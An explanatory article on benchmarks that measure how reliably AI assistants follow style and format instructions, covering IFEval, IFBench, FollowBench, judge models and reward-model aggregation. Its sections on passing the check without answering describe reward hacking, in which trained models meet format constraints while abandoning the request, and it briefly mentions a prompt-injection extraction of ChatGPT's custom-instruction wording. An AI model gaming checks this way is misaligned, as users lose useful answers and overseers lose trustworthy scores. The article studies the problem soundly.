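# Measuring whether AI assistants reliably follow style and format instructions in the system prompt

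## What is a style setting, and what would make it dependable?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude can give the same answer in two sentences or two pages, in paragraphs or bullet points, and in a casual or formal tone. A style setting is a standing instruction about these choices. Someone gives it once, and the assistant should then follow it in every reply. Users choose a style on a settings page. Companies that build products on a language model also choose one, in text their customers never see. For example, a bank may want its chatbot to be formal and brief, while a school may want short words and no slang.

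Assistants often follow such instructions but sometimes ignore them. Since 2023, researchers have built many tests to measure how often this happens and what affects it.

### How a setting reaches the model

A conversation with an assistant is a series of turns, each consisting of a user's message and the assistant's reply. At every turn, the product sends the language model one long text to continue. That text normally starts with the system prompt (or system message), followed by the earlier turns and then the user's new message. The operator, the company or developer that builds the product, writes the system prompt to tell the assistant how to behave throughout the conversation.

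Wherever the mechanism is public, changing a style setting adds words to the model's input, and those words are one of many influences on the reply. This differs from changing the font size in a word processor, which runs code that enlarges every letter.

Custom instructions, the standing preferences that a user writes in an assistant's settings, are the clearest example of a style setting. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) recommends them for lasting preferences such as a concise or friendly tone, or answers in tables. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives the limit as 1,500 characters on free accounts and 5,000 on most paid ones. When the feature appeared in July 2023, the developer Simon Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* reported wording that another developer had extracted from ChatGPT. ChatGPT gave the model the user's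 self-description with a note that it was "not relevant to 99% of requests" and an instruction to consider first whether the request was related to it, so the model also received OpenAI's advice on how much weight to give the user's words.

The advice was presumably given because ChatGPT could overlook custom instructions or "apply them when not intended", as OpenAI warned at launch. SlashGear's *ChatGPT's New Custom Instructions Let It Remember Things About You Between Chats* quotes this warning and describes the case of a programmer who asks for a recipe and gets it as code.

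Changes to custom instructions originally applied only to new conversations. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT‑5.1* (2025), they have also applied to ongoing conversations since November 2025, although OpenAI's April 2026 guide still mentions only new ones.

ChatGPT offers presets, which it calls personalities, for the many people who would rather pick a style from a menu than write instructions. OpenAI's help page lists six besides Default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. In its sample replies to the question of whether ants farm fungi, Efficient answers yes and names the tribe of ants, while Cynical gives the same fact and then mocks people who kill their houseplants. Another preset, Nerdy, which OpenAI retired in March 2026, was a passage of prose that OpenAI had written on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reproduces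 part of that system prompt, which began "You are an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human."

In December 2025, ChatGPT gained four finer controls, called characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* noted that some users were complaining at the time about the tone of a new model, GPT-5.2. Each control has only three settings (more, default and less), though the reviewer in TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* had hoped for sliders. The controls were still available in October 2026, when Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, advised office workers to turn all four down.

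OpenAI's help page, *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, says ChatGPT "will try to follow" the chosen style in the current chat and in new ones. *Configure and use styles*, from Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes four presets (Normal, Concise, Formal and Explanatory) and a way to build a style from samples of one's own writing. It also describes a box for style instructions that Claude "will follow exactly". That is a stronger claim than OpenAI's, but neither phrase measures how reliably the assistant follows a style.

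Researchers take most measurements by sending a system prompt straight to a model instead of using the settings page, because they can automate that and repeat it thousands of times. OpenAI tells developers that a system message has "a similar effect" to custom instructions, which is good reason to think the results carry over to the settings page, though perhaps not exactly.

### Format, style and who can check them

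A format instruction concerns the visible form of a reply, such as staying under 100 words, using no bullet points, or putting the title in capital letters. Instructions to be warm, keep a formal tone, or write for a ten-year-old are style instructions, because they concern the reply's manner.

Testers break both kinds into constraints. A constraint is one separately checkable requirement, so "answer formally, in under 100 words, without bullet points" contains three. A verifiable constraint, such as the word limit, is one that a short program can check without human or model judgment. No simple program can determine whether a reply is formal, so testers need human readers or a judge model, which is a language model that decides whether the reply meets the constraint. They often give the judge a rubric, which is a list of yes-or-no criteria. For formality, the criteria might include whether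 the reply avoids slang and whether it addresses the reader politely.

ChatGPT's characteristics fall on both sides of this line, and a program could check rather little of them as they stand.

| Characteristic | What "less" asks for | Kind | What a program could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A more neutral tone, at the same length and completeness | Style | The length, but not the tone |
| Enthusiasm | Calmer, more objective wording, at the same length and completeness | Style | The length, but not the calm |
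| Headers and lists | Fewer formatting elements, more paragraphs | Format | The number of elements, but there is no target to compare it with |
| Emoji | Few in chatty replies, none in informational ones | Format | The number of emoji, once somebody has decided which sort of reply it is |

The setting "less" doesn't specify an amount, so a single reply with two emoji neither passes nor fails. As Komando warns, "less" emoji means fewer, not zero, so a user who wants none would do better to write that explicitly. Testing "less" requires giving the assistant the same request with the setting on and off, then comparing the replies.

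The default in that comparison also changes from model to model. GPT‑5.1 was warmer by default than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the guide to its newest models, says that GPT-6.2 Astra writes more concisely by default than earlier models and advises developers to revisit lines like "be concise" in their system prompts. An operator who changes the model without revising the prompt may well get shorter replies than intended.

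### Why one default cannot suit everyone

*Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses a judge model to decide which of two replies better fits a given group's wishes. One group wants answers "short and to the point", without preamble. Another wants depth, with the reasoning laid out and more than one option to choose from, so no single reply will please both groups.

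Disagreement of this sort is common in the data that companies and researchers use to train assistants. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two large collections in which several people had rated the same pairs of replies. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in about 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other. The researchers labelled the causes in a sample of disagreements from each collection, sometimes giving several causes for one pair. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disagreements, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Most disagreements arose because raters had different preferences, while plain mistakes by a model accounted for a smaller share.

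Training tends to flatten these differences. In the usual method, developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score r, to the raters' choices, and then train the assistant to write replies that score highly. The standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, sets the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Each reply gets one score, whoever is rating. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that this method combines raters' preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it wins against all the others. The common description, that the assistant learns the average taste, is roughly right but imprecise.

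Suppose 55 of 100 raters like a short reply best, then a medium one, then a long one, while the other 45 like medium best, then long, then short. If every pair comes up equally often, raters choose the medium reply over the short one 45% of the time and over the long one every time, an average of 72.5%. The short reply averages 55% and the long one 22.5%. The reward model therefore ranks medium first, then short, then long, although most raters prefer the short reply and no rater has that full ranking. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues more generally that the single most likely reward function is often not the best one for any one person.

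Reward models also fail to reflect disagreement among raters. Zhang and colleagues trained one on pooled scores from a five-point scale. When raters agreed on which reply was better, the model's scores for the two replies differed by 1.57 points on average. When raters had strong and opposite preferences, the scores still differed by 1.34. Training an assistant on such scores therefore pushes it towards one side of a matter of taste almost as strongly as towards a reply that everybody prefers.

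A setting lets users undo some of this. The OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, argued that one default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs" when more than 800 million people use the product. But she also wrote that most people want directness at some times and empathy at others, from a single assistant that adapts. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reviews some experiments that point the same way. One, with a working voice assistant, found no reply style that was best overall. In another, a wordy restaurant recommendation made people more comfortable with their decision when dining with friends, but not when dining alone. A person's preferred length depends partly on the occasion, which a fixed setting can't take into account.

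### Judging taste and checking adherence

Researchers can measure adherence to a style instruction even where they have no agreed measure of quality. For example, anyone can check whether a reply is short, though whether a short reply is better is a matter of taste.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT‑5.1 has a neat example. A user tells the assistant to answer always in six words, then asks where to travel this summer. The older GPT-5 opens with a six-word question suggesting Japan and carries on for several more sentences. Asked "why there?", it is back to six words exactly. OpenAI shows GPT‑5.1 keeping to six every time, and a reader can confirm it by counting. As travel advice, though, GPT‑5.1's answer is a list of five countries with no reasons attached, and plenty of people would find the disobedient reply more useful. The count settles who followed the instruction and leaves the rest open.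 (It is also one conversation, which the seller picked, so it says nothing about how often either model slips.)

With style instructions, it is harder to separate whether a reply complies from whether the reader likes it, since someone has to read the reply and judge it. Compliance is still the narrower judgment, because two people can agree on whether a reply is formal even if one of them dislikes formality. A reply can also meet every constraint and still contain factual errors.

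### What a dependable setting would have to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the document that sets out how the company's models should behave, describes tone, depth and format as defaults that users and developers can steer. It also describes that document as partly a target, not a claim that the models already behave this way perfectly. A style setting's dependability is how often the model actually follows it. A single success proves little, because the same request can produce a reply that follows the setting one time and ignores it the next.

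A dependable setting should first of all work however it is worded. "Keep it brief" and "short answers, please" should have much the same effect, and neither should stop working because the user phrases a question oddly or changes the subject.

An assistant should also follow a style setting when other instructions are active, because the setting will rarely be the only one. A ChatGPT user can have a personality setting, four characteristics, custom instructions and saved memories active at once. Claude has offered similar options, and Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes account-wide instructions, separate instructions for each project, and styles, which can be used in any combination.

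A dependable style setting also has to keep working over time. Simo conceded that custom instructions had not always worked as they should, that banned em dashes still appeared, and that personalities drifted as a conversation went on. Simo promised that with GPT‑5.1 custom instructions would "stick across multiple turns", so a test of that promise has to check the thirtieth turn as well as the first.

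When a style setting conflicts with another instruction, users need to be able to predict which will prevail. The setting shouldn't always win, because someone who has asked for brevity in general may want a full essay today. OpenAI allows instructions in the conversation to adjust or obscure a personality, and a saved memory to override it. Email drafts, résumés and code follow the request and its context, not necessarily the chosen personality, so a plain résumé from an assistant set to Quirky is not a failure.

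Finally, the setting should change nothing else. OpenAI's description of reduced warmth, for example, requires the reply to keep "the same response length and completeness". A reply that has a neutral tone but leaves out half the advice has failed.

A style setting's side effects can reach people who never used it. From GPT‑5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced much of this to the Nerdy preset, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The training that taught models to follow the preset had inadvertently rewarded metaphors with creatures in them. As mentions rose during training in replies written with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in replies written without it. Comparing one user's replies with the preset on and off would therefore have missed part of the effect,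 because the training had changed both.

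## How does a program check a format instruction?

A program can check a word limit by counting the words, and a ban on commas by searching the reply for one. The most popular test of this kind is IFEval (Instruction-Following Eval), which came from Google in November 2023. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, limited it to verifiable constraints because human raters are slow and expensive and don't always agree, and judge models make mistakes. They left out instructions like "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for whether a reply follows them.

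### Building the prompts

IFEval has 25 types of constraint. Many resemble instructions people put in a style setting, such as a maximum number of words, an exact number of bullet points, a reply entirely in lowercase, or a list of forbidden words. Others have little to do with everyday writing, such as using a particular letter a set number of times, or giving two answers with six asterisks between them. Most types are templates with a blank to fill in, such as the N in "at most N words".

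Zhou and colleagues created 541 test prompts in four steps. They first added one to three random constraints to each ordinary request. Because random constraints can clash (one might ask for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words), they then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations. They used it again to reword the remaining prompts, so that the constraints weren't always phrased the same way. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand.

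Each constraint type has its own checking function, a short piece of code that takes a reply and returns true or false. The same reply always gets the same result, and anyone can rerun the test cheaply. But the function checks only its own constraint. For one IFEval prompt, the reply must say who built the first artificial ice rink, where and in what year, in fewer than 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a reply that named the wrong builder would pass if it were short enough.

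IFEval puts its constraints in the user's message, next to the request itself, and the conversation ends after one reply. A style setting comes earlier in the model's input and has to govern later requests that never mention it. A high IFEval score therefore shows that a model can follow a format instruction it has just received, which is a much easier test than following a standing one. (IHEval, a later benchmark, reuses IFEval's checks to study system prompts.)

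### One reply, four scores

Even an exact check can give the wrong result. If a user asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the assistant puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text will stop a simple program from finding the phrase. IFEval therefore checks every reply twice. The strict check uses the unedited reply, while the loose check also tries edited versions.

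Three edits are possible: removing the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, removing the first line (in case it is something like "Sure, here it is:"), and removing the last line (in case it is "Hope it helps."). The program tries every combination of these edits, including none at all, which makes eight versions. A constraint passes the loose check if any version satisfies it:

$$\text{loose}(y, c) = \max_{t \in T}\ \text{strict}(t(y), c)$$

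Here y is the reply, c is the constraint, T is the set of eight ways to edit the reply, and "strict" is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

IFEval then calculates two pass rates, each with a strict and a loose version, for four scores in total. The constraint-level pass rate is the share of individual constraints that are met, and the response-level pass rate is the share of replies that meet every constraint in their prompt. Zhou and colleagues call these instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy.

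Suppose a user asks an assistant to explain why the sky looks blue in at least 20 words and without commas. The assistant's first line is "Sure, here is the answer:" and its second is "Air scatters blue light more strongly than red light so blue reaches us from every side." Together the two lines have 21 words, and the first has a comma after "Sure".

| Version of the reply | At least 20 words | No commas |
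|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Pass (21 words) | Fail (one comma) |
| First line removed | Fail (16 words) | Pass |

The other six versions don't change the result. On the strict check, the reply meets one of the two constraints, so its constraint-level score is 50% and its response-level score is 0%. On the loose check, both scores are 100% because each constraint passes in at least one version, even though no single version passes both. The reply needs the words in its opening line to reach 20, and the loose check counts that line for one constraint but ignores it for the other.

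Zhou and colleagues treat the loose check as a complement to the strict one and warn that it can pass replies that should fail, such as one that meets a word limit only after the check removes its first line. For a style setting, the strict response-level rate is closest to what a user experiences, since the user sees the whole reply, including an opening "Sure".

An unexplained "IFEval score" could be any of four rates, which differ noticeably. When Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4 in November 2023, its response-level rate was 76.9% on the strict check and 79.3% on the loose one, and its constraint-level rates were 83.6% and 85.4%.

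### Practising for the test

Leading models now score close to the maximum. In October 2026, LLM Reference's *IFEval*, a page that collects scores for 151 models, listed a top score of 96.8. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, was second. Its name indicates about 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

This is partly because developers train their models on the same kinds of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that many technical reports on new models have a section on improving this skill, most often by generating practice examples. The report on Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes combining artificial requests with constraints from IFEval's own list. A model trained this way has practised the kinds of constraint used in the test, even though it may never have seen the test prompts.

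To test whether the skill extends to other constraints, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 58 new constraint types and 300 prompts. The requests are previously unreleased ones from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

A few of the new constraints could easily appear in someone's settings, such as staying within a word range or ending every sentence with an emoji. Many are closer to puzzles, for example using only words with a prime number of letters or writing two statements for every question. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that some may seem contrived.

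When IFBench appeared in July 2025, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on it, while many leading models were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted, learning IFEval's 25 constraints but not how to follow constraints in general. But the team also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the gap between the two benchmarks reflects difficulty as well as unfamiliarity.

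One of their training experiments helps separate the two. They trained a model on constraints with numbers in one range and tested it on another range. For sentence limits, for example, they trained it on 20 to 40 and tested it on 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range. A limit of ten sentences is no harder to understand than a limit of thirty, so the difference must come largely from what the model was trained on. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

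Results from Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, also show how much training on one benchmark improves scores on another. They based their training data on 433 of IFEval's prompts and kept the other 108 for testing. The model learned from pairs of replies, one that met the constraints and one that didn't, including pairs for altered versions of the same constraints. Scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 71.2% to 90.7% on the held-out IFEval prompts, but only from 26.5% to 32.0% on IFBench.

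The same method helped another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, more on IFBench (from 22.5% to 36.4%) than on IFEval (from 80.6% to 88.0%). So training on familiar constraints can help with unfamiliar ones, but how much it helps is hard to predict from the IFEval score. Both models still failed more than 60% of IFBench's prompts.

### Using the checker as a teacher

Developers can also use a checking function to train a model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several replies to the same prompt, a program scores each one, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Pyatkin and colleagues used 16 replies per prompt and 60,000 to 100,000 prompts in most experiments. The prompts drew on IFEval's 25 constraint types and 29 new ones, none of which appear in IFBench.

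They began with a version of Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. The IFBench gain is large for constraints the model had never been trained on, but the gap between the benchmarks only narrowed from about 56 points to 48. The IFBench score rose most on constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1. On constraints that involve counting, it rose from 45.3 to 53.1.

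Models trained on up to five or six constraints at once did better than those trained on up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. Leaving all length constraints or all keyword constraints out of the training lowered the IFEval score most. Leaving out those on capital letters or format made hardly any difference, which suggests that models can learn some format rules without being trained on them specifically.

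IFBench also has a two-stage version, in which the model answers normally and the user then asks for a rewrite that meets a constraint. After training on ordinary prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 45.9 on the standard version and 71.7 on the rewrites. A model trained from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which lacks the usual assistant training, scored slightly lower on the rewrites than on the standard version. Asking again when an assistant ignores a format instruction may therefore help with some models but not others.

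### IFBench in autumn 2026

IFBench stayed difficult for about a year. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, dropped IFBench from its overall index of model ability because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models well. The company still runs it on new releases. In November, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* ranked Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%.

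These scores use the loose measure, the more forgiving of the two at the response level. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a run of 294 single-turn questions with five attempts at each. Even the best model therefore failed about one attempt in six. The company calls the benchmark saturated because the leading models' scores are close together, although those scores are still well short of 100%.

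A high rank on IFBench doesn't mean a model is strong overall either. When the company dropped IFBench, MiniMax-M3 scored 44 on its overall index and Claude Fable 5 scored 60. Some of the rise in IFBench scores may again come from training for the test, since Pyatkin and colleagues published their training prompts and code with it.

### Passing the check without answering

Pyatkin and colleagues noticed that their training could lead a model to focus on the format instructions and neglect the question. One prompt was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords, including "shoulder" and at least five uses of "interview". An overtrained model wrote the keywords repeatedly in bold and never mentioned the price of flowers.

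This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the scoring. It also showed up in the trained Tülu model's average score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares replies for general quality. That score fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

The researchers then added a reward model, which scores how well a reply answers the request. A reply that passed at least one check received a bonus if its reward model score was high and a penalty if not. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the earlier gain was lost.

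Reward hacking occurs in leading models as well as small experimental ones. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, gave leading models IFBench requests with and without their constraints. Three judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well each reply answered the underlying request. Every model scored well without the constraints. With them, the models that passed the most checks tended to get the lowest ratings and show the largest drops.

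In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered a request with a full explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the request also required exactly five numbers, the whole reply was "No. 0 1 2 3 4." IFBench counts that reply as a complete success, but the judges rated it 2.00.

Quality can drop even when a model hasn't cheated. For example, IFBench includes a constraint that each word in a one-sentence summary must start with the next letter of the alphabet, and nobody can write a natural summary that way. The five numbers are different, because an ordinary explanation could easily contain them.

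Yoon and colleagues also compared versions of OLMo 3, an open family of models, from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs, the later version passed more checks and gave worse answers. That training included other tasks as well, so it doesn't isolate the cause. For a cleaner comparison, they trained five small models themselves, using only the checker as a reward, and then trained the same models with a method of their own called CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following). Averaged over the five, the results on IFBench were:

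| Training | Replies that pass every check | Answer quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Checker only | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

Training with the checker alone lowered quality by 2.05 points on prompts where a model had previously failed and now passed, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it had passed all along.

One user wanted definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but didn't put them in a list. After checker-only training, it listed the four names without definitions, which passed the check. The CALIF version gave four definitions, each with the right marker. Another user wanted an explanation of some computer code, with no word used more than five times in the explanation. The checker-only model replied with the single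 word "config".

### How CALIF works

CALIF tries to reward replies that meet the constraint and still look like answers. Before training starts, the original model writes two replies to each request x, one with the constraints and one without. For any reply y, the method then calculates how probable its words are, on average, as a response to the request alone:

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

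Here π is the probability that the original model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), given the request and the tokens before it, and |y| is the number of tokens. A string of bold keywords is a very unlikely reply to a question about flower prices, so it gets a low value.

The original model's two replies set a lower limit ℓ₀, from the reply with constraints, and an upper limit ℓ₁, from the reply without them. If r is the share of constraints that a new reply passes, its reward in the usual case, where ℓ₀ is no higher than ℓ₁, is

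$$R = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ r + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } r > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A reply that passes the check but hardly resembles an answer still gets some reward, but not the bonus. The upper limit is there because very probable text can be repetitive. When Yoon and colleagues rewarded probability without a limit, their smallest model began to repeat itself. Its average reply grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and its quality score fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

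They also had a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare CALIF's replies directly with those from checker-only training. The judge saw each of 1,500 pairs twice, in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. CALIF won 1,065 comparisons, tied 213 and lost 222. With a tie worth half a win, that is

$$\frac{1065 + 0.5 \times 213}{1500} = 78.1\%$$

CALIF achieves less than half of the checker-only method's gain in passes, so it reduces the conflict between format and content without removing it. It does better than the standard precaution of penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised the pass rate only from 22.2% before training to 23.0%, while CALIF raised it to 28.8% with no loss of quality.

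Yoon and colleagues then tested the models on three benchmarks in which a judge model scores replies on a wider range of requirements, including some that no simple program can check. CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while checker-only training did so in 14. Checker-only training beat CALIF in only a few cases, all on format, the category closest to what the models had practised.

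## How is tone scored when no program can check it?

Most benchmarks for style instructions use a judge model to give a yes or no for each constraint. The score therefore depends on the judge as well as the assistant, and a poor judge can make a reliable assistant look unreliable, or the reverse.

### Adding one constraint at a time

An early benchmark of this kind appeared in October 2023, a month before IFEval. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, sorted constraints into five types: content, situation, style, format and example. Each starting request comes in five versions, called levels, and each level adds one more constraint of the same type. The first two levels look like this:

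| Type | Starting request | Level 1 | Level 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Recommend five films | Chinese films only | Released before 1990 |
| Situation | How can I get more done when working from home? | The user has worked remotely since the pandemic began | The user has a small child at home |
| Style | How did US states get their names? | In the style of Shakespeare | With a touch of humour |
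| Format | Why can I see the moon during the day? | In a table of reasons and explanations | At most 20 words per explanation |
| Example | A question that follows five sample questions with answers | All the samples share one layout | The samples use two layouts, and the model must copy the one that fits |

FollowBench has 820 instructions, including a sixth set that mixes the types. The style part has 30 questions, each at five levels. A language model drafted the style constraints, and people reviewed and corrected them. The suggestions in the drafting prompt included tone and emotion, but also satire, deliberate ambiguity and the manner of a particular author, so some of the constraints are more theatrical than what most people would put in a settings page.

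### What the judge sees

In FollowBench, programs score the requests that have a definite right answer. A preview version of GPT-4 from November 2023 judges the open-ended requests, including all the style ones.

The judge's prompt contains the original request, then the versions with one constraint, two constraints, and so on, and finally the assistant's reply to the last version. The judge must identify the constraint added at each step, decide whether the reply meets it, and end with a list of yeses and noes. Showing every version helps because nothing in a long instruction marks where one constraint ends and the next begins. Comparing the two Shakespeare versions, for example, makes it obvious that humour is a separate requirement.

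To test the judge, Jiang and colleagues asked three experts whether each of 100 replies met all its constraints, and took the majority view as correct. The judge agreed with the majority on 88% of the replies, or 79% without the chain of versions. Agreement was only 67% with a standard prompt that asks for an overall quality score from 0 to 10, counting anything above 5 as a pass. An overall quality score is therefore a poor measure of whether a reply followed instructions.

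The experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. With only 100 replies, these figures have margins of error of six to eight points, so the judge wasn't necessarily more consistent than the experts. Few of the replies were about style, because the 100 covered all five types. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) also concludes from the drop in agreement that a FollowBench result depends on how the researchers word their request to the judge, and that others can repeat it only while the same version of the judge is available.

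One of the judge's explanations shows it relying on both its own knowledge and the reply's claims. The instruction asked for three domestic animals that aren't dogs, weigh under 100 kg, can swim, and have four legs and hair. A model called WizardLM suggested cats, rabbits and hamsters. The judge failed the reply on swimming because hamsters aren't natural swimmers, but for cats and rabbits it only noted that the reply mentions they can swim. A judge can check a claim about hamsters against what it knows, but it has no such fact to check when scoring "a touch of humour".

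### Three scores from the same verdicts

FollowBench turns the verdicts into three scores. The hard satisfaction rate (HSR) is the response-level pass rate, and the soft satisfaction rate (SSR) is the constraint-level pass rate. For m instructions with n constraints each,

$$\text{HSR} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij} \qquad\qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_{ij}$$

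where s is 1 if reply i meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't. The third score, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the number of levels in a row, starting from level 1, at which the model meets every constraint. FollowBench averages it over all the starting requests.

Suppose a user asks how tides work, and the assistant writes a new reply at each level:

| Level | Constraint added | Constraints met | Soft rate | Hard rate |
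|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Friendly tone | 1 of 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | Words a ten-year-old knows | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | A touch of humour | 2 of 3 | 67% | 0% |
| 4 | Told as a story | 4 of 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | A hopeful ending | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0% |
| Average | | | 89% | 60% |

The CSL is 2, because the failure at level 3 ends the run and the success at level 4 doesn't count. Recoveries like this are common. When GPT-4 failed at one level, it also failed at higher levels only 42.2% of the time, compared with 64.0% for a small model, ChatGLM3-6B. Jiang and colleagues treat the CSL as roughly the most constraints a model can handle and put GPT-4's limit at about three, but GPT-4 recovered too often for that to be a firm limit.

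### Style looked easier than format

These are some of the original hard satisfaction rates, from models that are now obsolete:

| Model | Style, level 1 | Style, level 5 | Format, level 1 | Format, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.7% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 36.7% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 80.0% | 33.3% | 80.0% | 23.3% |

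Jiang and colleagues conclude that many models are good at adapting their style. When given five constraints, Llama 2 70B met all of them more than twice as often for style as for format. But each percentage comes from only 30 replies, so a single reply changes it by 3.3 points. GPT-4 was also judging its own replies. Style constraints may also be easier to satisfy, since a judge might accept a few uses of "thou" as Shakespearean, while a 21-word explanation breaks a 20-word limit.

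Newer scores for two small open models cover only FollowBench as a whole. Li and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct met every constraint in 50.9% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 51.5%. Their training method, which uses only constraints that code can check, raised these scores to at most 57.5% and 57.2%. Training on checkable rules can therefore help a little with uncheckable ones, but it can also hurt. Another method they tested, SPAR, raised Qwen's IFBench score by about seven points but lowered its FollowBench score to 29.6%, so a good result on program-checked constraints doesn't guarantee a good result on style.

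### Testing the judges

Two benchmarks from March 2026 test judge models on far more than 100 replies.

In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 replies from 16 models to 842 instructions, 247 of which had a system prompt. Two people independently decided which constraints each reply met, and a third settled disagreements. If an instruction came with a checking program, the researchers used its result instead. They then compared the verdicts of 22 judge models with these labels.

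*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,486 cases, each pairing one reply with one criterion. To keep the difficult cases, the researchers first had four judge models go through each full checklist, then discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The four models next judged each remaining criterion separately and gave reasons. If they now agreed, the case joined an Easy set of 2,034. Otherwise, two models with stronger reasoning read the four explanations and decided. Cases on which those two agreed formed a Hard set of 1,452, and the researchers discarded the rest.

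RubricEval therefore uses models' verdicts as its correct answers. In a sample of 160, these matched human verdicts 85% of the time, so a judge is sometimes marked wrong for a correct verdict.

RubricEval measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the reply meets and on criteria that it doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, scored 84.4% on the Easy set and 56.0% on the Hard set. On the Hard set, GPT-5.1 scored 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.0%. o3 scored highest, at 84.8%, but it was one of the two models that supplied the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.7%, but it was one of the four judges whose disagreements defined the Hard set, so its low score partly reflects how the set was chosen.

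Both studies used older models, and today's best models may well be better judges. But Wen and colleagues found that replies from stronger assistants were harder to judge, perhaps because their mistakes are subtler. Improvements in assistants may therefore offset some of the improvement in judges.

### Judges miss broken rules

Wen and colleagues report two F1 scores for each judge, one for constraints that the reply met and one for constraints that it broke. An F1 score combines precision P (how many of the violations a judge reports are real) and recall R (how many of the real violations it finds):

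$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A perfect judge scores 1. In IF-RewardBench, replies met 74.6% of constraints, so a judge that always answered yes would have a precision of 0.746, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.85 on the met constraints, although it would never find a violation. The last row of the table shows this imaginary judge for comparison.

| Judge | F1 on met constraints | F1 on broken constraints |
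|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 0.923 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
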